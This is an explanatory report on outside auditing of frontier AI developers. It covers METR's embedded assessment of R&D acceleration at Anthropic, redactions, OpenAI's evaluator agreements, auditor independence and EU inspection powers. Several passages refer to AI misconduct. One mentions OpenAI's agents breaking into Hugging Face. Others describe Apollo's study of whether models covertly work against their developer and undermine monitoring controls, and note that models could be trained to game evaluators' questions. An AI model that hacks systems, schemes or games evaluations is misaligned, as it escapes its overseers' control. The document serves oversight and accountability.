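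UNMOVIC regained some independence from the governments that had lent staff to UNSCOM, but it risked knowing less because it had to build up its own expertise. Iraq kept its inspectors out for almost three years after it was created. Once admitted, they had the sort of access UNSCOM had been promised.

The OPCW protects well against leaks, but it gives up independence in a different way from the inspectorate in Iraq. Inspected states can strike inspectors from the list in advance, set the confidentiality level of the information they hand over, and keep the findings from the public. These rules make a corporate secret much safer than it was in Iraq, but they leave outsiders with little means of telling a thorough inspection from a timid one. That trade-off is probably acceptable for routine visits to chemical plants whose owners mostly obey the law, but it would be a bad one where the public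 trusted an inspectorate mainly because it could read the findings.

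## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

In 2026, people from the nonprofit METR worked inside Anthropic. They had only an agreement with the company, whereas OPCW inspectors enter chemical plants under a treaty. The agreement let Anthropic remove material from what they published. METR had previously had to rely on what OpenAI attested about its own internal tests. In November, the METR team published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and warned that readers could not see most of the best evidence for it.

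### Who pays METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on course to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a separate nonprofit, according to METR's *Updates*.

Most of METR's money comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it access to models and large quantities of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell model use. METR uses these for its own research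 and engineering as well as for evaluations.

METR has no fee to lose if it annoys a developer, but it still needs access that only the developer can give, and the free tokens would be expensive to replace. In October, Anthropic said evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial criteria, but it is less clear whether it meets the operational one.

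METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose any that remain in the relevant report. Critics have still attacked its ties to the industry. The best evidence of its independence is probably what it has published about Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

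Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. But it was free to end METR's access instead, and another company might respond to criticism as Iran did when it removed two IAEA inspectors within two weeks of a report it disliked.

### From the pledge to the terms

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". An open letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set conditions for such evaluations, but the companies and evaluators were negotiating the details in private.

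Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with those talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take proprietary information to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because the sources are anonymous and the talks were changing quickly, the accounts are better evidence of what the companies wanted than of the terms they obtained.

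Both measures would have drawbacks. Officials may accompany an IAEA inspector through a plant, which does little harm while she is weighing cylinders. But an AI evaluator learns a lot from conversations, and an engineer may be less frank about a rushed safety test if a colleague is listening. The bar on working at two companies is easier to justify, but it would strain a small organisation. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it lists about 25 technical staff. If it had to place six different people at each of those companies, it would need 30.

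Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see the information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and the use of internal tools and systems. They had almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto their conclusions. It could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted. METR described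 that power more fully when it published its assessment in November.

| Question | Terms between Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | Anthropic |
| What could METR's staff reach? | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's own risk team |
| Could Anthropic block publication? | It had no veto over METR's risk analysis |
| What could Anthropic redact from the November assessment? | Any non-public information |
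| What could METR tell readers about redactions? | Whether Anthropic had made any, and whether a finding depended significantly on what was missing |
| Who paid? | METR took no payment, but used free tokens from Anthropic |

Anthropic also said it was working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with several more organisations.

These terms improved on those of a few weeks earlier. On 1 September, METR (2026) published a summary of the tests it ran on Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic deployed the model. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed. In the November assessment, Anthropic could remove information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so.

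The arrangement resembles the one Charnock and colleagues propose, except that they want the developer's right to delete information to be narrow. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" is about as broad as it could be, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Anthropic could in principle have redacted all the evidence for METR's verdict and left only the verdict.

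Whether this amounts to "editorial control" depends on what "key findings" means. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, so Anthropic kept Amodei's pledge in a narrow sense. Readers who thought the pledge also let evaluators decide which evidence to publish got less than they expected.

### Eleven weeks of evidence

METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may produce dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can test or prepare for them.

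METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Amodei's pledge and was nearly over when Anthropic announced its terms. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected.

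Accounts differ on whether METR used Anthropic's unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR lacked "unrestricted access" to them, which might suggest it had some access. According to Brinsa, METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models for this assessment, and worked from scores and other records. The confusion may come from METR's separate tests of models shortly before their release. For Mythos 5.1, METR states that Anthropic gave it access for 10 business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues set for their lowest level. The November estimate therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's measurements of its own unreleased models, which METR could question but did not repeat.

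Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as making a program pass a set of tests, has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the estimate comes from a composite score based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The statistical margin ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, but it covered only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1 to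 2.9 times, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well.

METR also got a lower figure, 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. To explain the difference, it suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's older models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make ordinary progress afterwards look like a surge. However, scores from the newest unreleased models, which an outsider studying only released models would have missed, made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

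It was harder to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased the computing power it uses for training faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if progress had doubled from one unit a year to two, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra unit, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 units a year without it. METR called its estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

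The interviews help explain why. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who prepares ten experiments in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

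### The private risk report

METR published a second document on the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had issued the risk report in August in public and private versions, and METR had read both.

In its public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

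The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the line and how unsure the company was. The public learned this only because an outsider had read both versions and could say so. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company is supposed to start treating automated research as a serious risk.

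The arrangement worked well in this part of the assessment. METR could correct the public record without publishing a training method or a model's design, because the correction needed only a number and a few phrases.

### Why the evidence was also a trade secret

The main assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice from METR that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the assessment's conclusions. Anthropic said it removed this material because it was confidential and could help competitors develop AI faster.

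Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy for scaling up models safely, defended the decision on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers now had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

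Outsiders don't know what the missing passages contain, but METR's question made a conflict between giving evidence and protecting secrets likely. For example, an evaluator might learn that Anthropic's engineers used to spend ten days on one stage of training, and that a model now completes it overnight. This would be excellent evidence that AI is speeding up research, but publishing it would show competitors which stage to automate next. Writing only that "some stages are faster" would protect the secret but give readers almost no information.

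The same problem could arise with simpler facts. To prove that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, METR would have to show how much compute Anthropic used and when, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive. To prove that the trend continued after the last public release, METR would have to publish the scores and dates of unreleased models, which would reveal to competitors how far ahead Anthropic was.

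METR had a harder task than inspectors at a centrifuge plant, who can learn what they need from the pipes without examining the rotor, which is the valuable secret. METR had been asked, in effect, to assess how well the secret itself worked and why it had improved. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with evidence about a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

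Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If rapid progress is dangerous, as Amodei argues, then publishing instructions for going faster would be dangerous even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in withholding them. However, the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and the company would have made many of them for that reason alone. Readers cannot tell which motive led to a given redaction, or whether Anthropic removed a whole piece of evidence where a rounded figure would have been safe. METR said that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they were meant to hide.

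METR partly made up for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers roughly where the gaps are and which conclusions depend on them, which is more than the public learns from an OPCW inspection. But it does not let anyone check METR's reasoning. This matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another competent team might reach a different conclusion from it, and METR's own team was not unanimous. Readers could more safely take METR's word for a plain fact, such as whether a safeguard was switched on.

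A second auditor with the same access could test METR's interpretation without publishing any more of the evidence. That would increase Anthropic's risk of leaks somewhat, but much less than lifting the redactions would.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had persuaded many people to expect faster progress. He added that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, less than a year away. Others could draw more modest conclusions from the published range, which includes a speed-up of only 1.3 times. The people who disagree cannot see the redacted evidence that might help settle the question.

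### How METR keeps secrets

Anthropic fears that evaluators might leak its secrets, so METR's precautions matter. METR described them publicly in general terms in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed (which only staff assigned to the project may see). It labels documents and chat channels with their level, so nobody has to remember which level applies.

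When a company gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is, and call the developer "the playful-panda lab". Only the researchers working on that evaluation can question the model or read its answers. They also work on a secret copy of METR's software, so colleagues on other projects do not see changes that might reveal confidential information.

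Many of the rules deal with accidental leaks. A calendar entry can reveal a company's name on the display outside a meeting room. If a METR employee tells a journalist that it has no access to a certain model, the journalist can narrow down which models METR can access. An employee's bet on a public prediction market might reveal inside knowledge. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

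The rules also limit what staff may say about developers. Staff may discuss specific points that public information supports, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to a certain capability. This is sensible, because such a remark from someone with inside access would be a leak. The public therefore learns what METR's staff find inside a company mainly through METR's official reports, and in November Anthropic could redact those.

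METR has also had to defend its systems against outsiders. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Working on Anthropic's hardware should reduce this risk because the most sensitive records can stay on Anthropic's systems. Similarly, a state can keep a plant's drawings on its own premises when IAEA inspectors need to read them.

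Codenames and separate teams do less to stop evaluators from taking what they remember to a later job. METR's need-to-know rules resemble those of the IAEA, but its public description mentions no duty that continues after an employee leaves and no cooling-off period before joining a developer. Even the restriction that Reuters reported would only prevent an evaluator from working at two companies at the same time, so an evaluator could finish at one and move straight to its competitor.

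## The White House accord and OpenAI's four assessors

Anthropic decided on its own to admit METR, but on 29 September 2026 six companies jointly promised, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to have outsiders check their safety controls. President Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence, and that same day he told federal agencies to use it.

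### One page of commitments

The accord is two pages long, and one page is signatures. It contains four commitments. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company deals with the problems.

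The accord adds no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

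At first the commitments had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published dates that the companies had agreed on with its AI task force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies are the same six, except that SpaceX is now named in place of xAI.

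| Deadline | What each company committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for these controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

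Stan notes that the companies set no date by which an auditor must finish. A developer that signs a contract with an auditor on 30 December will have met its deadline, even if the auditor doesn't start until the summer and examines only one filter.

The dates are also in an awkward order, because the auditor has to be in place a month before the minimum standards. The two sides may therefore settle the scope of the work before there is anything to measure the controls against. The auditor could spend that month advising on the standards, but it would then be judging controls it had helped to design.

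The accord also does not define an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules because she heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments.

### OpenAI's agreements

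OpenAI has presented its recent agreements with four outside assessors as a way to keep its commitments under the accord. It had already promised more than the accord calls for. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI said outside groups would assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

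On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of most of the projects. Two of the assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Question | People and time | Access |
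|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and records, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform |
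| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase limited to that run; a later test of OpenAI's monitors is agreed only provisionally | Samples of the model from different stages of the run, with transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their raw written reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |

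The projects differ in how much the assessor decides. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the selected run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be useful, but Goodfire is helping OpenAI more than checking its claims on behalf of outsiders.

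None of the four assessors seems to have the access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concluded that they fell short of the September pledge.

Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. As written, this power is narrower than a state's right to refuse an IAEA inspector, which requires no reason. But OpenAI chose Transluce, whereas a state cannot choose its inspectorate.

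Transluce can ask for more access during its assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will state what Transluce asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. Requests are easy to make and refusals become public, so OpenAI has some reason to grant more access.

### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two public reports, each with its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Amodei had promised the same limit at Anthropic in September, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

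This limit depends on OpenAI's motive, which is hard to prove. If Apollo found that a monitor had missed half of the test cases, the figure would be both unfavourable and confidential, and OpenAI could object to it on grounds of confidentiality. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question". The limit still helps, because OpenAI has to give a reason other than embarrassment and Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions.

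Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how this limits the findings.

For example, an engineer might mention that the team switched off a monitor for two weeks to save computing power. To make this public, Apollo would need either a log that shows the gap or a formal statement from OpenAI. This requirement is reasonable, since the engineer might be misremembering or describing a test system. But much of what an embedded assessor learns is not written down. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents can be as useless as none. Under Apollo's terms, an undocumented fact can become public only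 if OpenAI confirms it.

Transluce's agreement bars it outright from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will study at least one. A developer may use such a model for months before releasing it, or never release it, so the public could miss the findings about OpenAI's most capable systems.

However, the unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, after raising them with its contact at OpenAI and the company's executives. This fits the accord, under which auditors report to a board committee, but every step of the dispute process stays within OpenAI's own structure.

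### A dispute over access

Apollo publicly disagreed with OpenAI less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision in public while the two sides were still talking, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

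OpenAI might have meant to add more models later, since Chen used the word "initial" and OpenAI had announced a first stage with "selected" models. But Apollo is supposed to check, among other claims, that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use, and it could not verify that with records from part of one model's training. In a memo, Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, similarly judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was meant to assess.

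EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, perhaps because it had secured the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work. That right helped somewhat in December, when outsiders learned of the problem before the reports were due. But Apollo could not force OpenAI to give it more access, and its main alternative was to leave.

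### Three dismissals

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

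A week later, the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither side has published what the researchers shared or what permission they had. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, or its partners could not rely on its promises of confidentiality. But whoever is right, other employees who don't know what was permitted will probably share much less than the rules allow.

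The rule on employees' statements could make this worse. When Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to something, the company learns that an employee has said it. If only four people knew that a monitor was off, the company can narrow the source to those four. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs might not mention the monitor.

OpenAI could reduce the fear by telling its staff in writing which assessors they may talk to and about what, and by promising not to punish anyone for what they say within those limits. Assessors could help by looking for a document before asking for an attestation, and by sending several requests together so that no single one points to a particular conversation.

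### Who counts as independent

Developers and officials also disagree about whether the existing evaluators are suited to the job. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider them too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, which METR examined, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR.

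Critics have also attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI a grave danger to humanity, and an evaluator who entered the field out of that fear might be too quick to find a threat. An evaluator with a friend or spouse at a developer might instead go easy on it. The same person could have both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

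METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The funding point is important but doesn't address personal ties. The timing is a better answer to the charge, although it would help to know when talks about the board seat began. METR also has a new agreement with OpenAI, so the tie could matter more in future than it did in the summer.

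AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. They are right, and METR probably could not find 25 people who understand reinforcement learning and have no ties to those developers. But this is a better reason to disclose such ties than to ignore them.

Working inside a company can also create new ties. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR's November assessment suggests that capture is not inevitable, since METR publicly disputed Anthropic's description of its own progress. But METR had been inside for only eleven weeks, a short time for such friendships to form.

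Musk's alternative, that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, would be worse because it would give each company's secrets to the people best able to use them. Professional audit firms are a more serious option. Desai argues that these firms have spent decades developing standards for competence, independence and quality control in finance and cybersecurity. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they begin, work to defined criteria, and have their work independently reviewed. She concedes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals know different things, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

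Established firms already meet many of the conditions Desai proposes, so a firm that sells the service would benefit from them. Their staff are also less likely to be married to someone on a developer's board. But the company under audit normally pays them, a problem that METR and Transluce avoid. A firm that knows how to test whether a control exists may also need outside help to test whether a model can get around it.

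### The federal testing centre

A government could employ the auditors itself. In the United States, they might work for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small body in the Commerce Department that tests new AI models for safety. CAISSI does not depend on developers for money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

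In November, ABC News cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar story by The Information in October, which said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. That report said the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

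Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that it has changed any. But Kratsios also attended the December meeting where the companies agreed on their deadlines, so an official who helps run a self-policing policy may also supervise the people whose tests could show that it is failing. CAISSI's staff lack the protection given to IAEA inspectors, who may not take instructions from any government.

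Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and it would benefit from both. It fired one director within days in April, lost the next after a few months, and has had only an acting head since. It has stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. Without those reports, the centre can't reassure anyone outside the government, though the dates don't show that the White House was responsible for these problems.

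OpenAI has argued that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that outside groups such as Apollo can do the job. It has also asked policymakers to give CAISI, the government's tester, more money and support. While CAISI remains weak, more depends on private testers and on the terms that developers offer them.

### Safeguards for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed plan for making those private auditors trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues published it in January 2026, before the accord, and its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organisations would gain from a larger market for audits, so their support for expanding it is weaker evidence than it looks. But several of the plan's safeguards would also restrict them.

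One option is a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. A strict version would have delayed the Anthropic employee who went to METR. A narrower rule might bar former employees from auditing their old company for a year but let them work on others, which would be easier for a small organisation to manage. Brundage and colleagues also propose disclosure of financial ties, but that would not necessarily cover a marriage or a close friendship, so the rule would need to be broader to meet the objections raised in September.

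They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company they audit. For example, all developers might pay into a common fund, and a third party could assign the auditors. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit can prove. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge a particular system. This was the highest level that existing practice had reached in January. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the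 leading companies.

OpenAI's four projects probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The assessors see a lot that was previously closed to outsiders, but each examines only one part of training or testing, and Apollo has to take OpenAI's word for some of its information. The accord's signatories did not say which level they were aiming for, and its wording fits either, so a customer who learns that a model has "passed an external audit" will not know how much assurance that provides.

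Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit report state the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might approve a set of controls in January for a model that the developer replaces in March. The accord sets deadlines only for hiring an auditor, so a company could keep citing an old report.

The paper proposes to decide who is qualified through a tiered accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors". This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. That would keep day-to-day decisions out of the White House, though a government that wanted weak standards could still refuse to approve strong ones. Until such a body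 exists, each of the six companies will decide whether the auditor it hires by 31 December is qualified.

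## Audits under European and American law

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own auditors and decided how much the auditors could see. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has allowed the European Commission to choose an auditor itself and demand access to the weights. The Commission's AI Office exercises this power. American law is weaker and more scattered. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require them nationally.

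### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out. An American developer must therefore answer to inspectors in Brussels or give up the EU market.

The AI Office would normally start by requesting documents. Article 91, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission ask for the records the Act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. In the example of the model that supposedly never learned virology, the Office could ask what the data filter looked for and how much got past it.

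Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can test the model when the documents don't give it enough information to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to matter across the EU. Such an investigation is most likely to follow a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. Its request to the developer must give reasons, set a deadline and warn of fines.

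Article 92 mentions access through software interfaces and "source code" but not weights. That was an odd gap, because a language model's source code reveals little about what the model has learned. The European Commission filled it with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which allows for access to the weights and the computers that host the model, and for inspecting and changing the model's internal state while it runs. Access may extend to everything the developer's employees can reach. But it must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Office could not demand the weights to answer a question that a few hundred prompts would settle.

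The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work. A developer that could read the logs would learn which questions the evaluators asked, and could train the next model to answer them well. But Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connected to a server and which files they opened, to protect against leaks by evaluators. The regulation allows the Commission to stop logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A sensible compromise would be a log that neither the developer nor the evaluator can read alone, though the regulation does not mention one.

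A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

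### Objecting to a named expert

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them from the Act's scientific panel, from a standing list it builds through an open call, or through the EU's procedures for buying services. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the developer to pay for their work.

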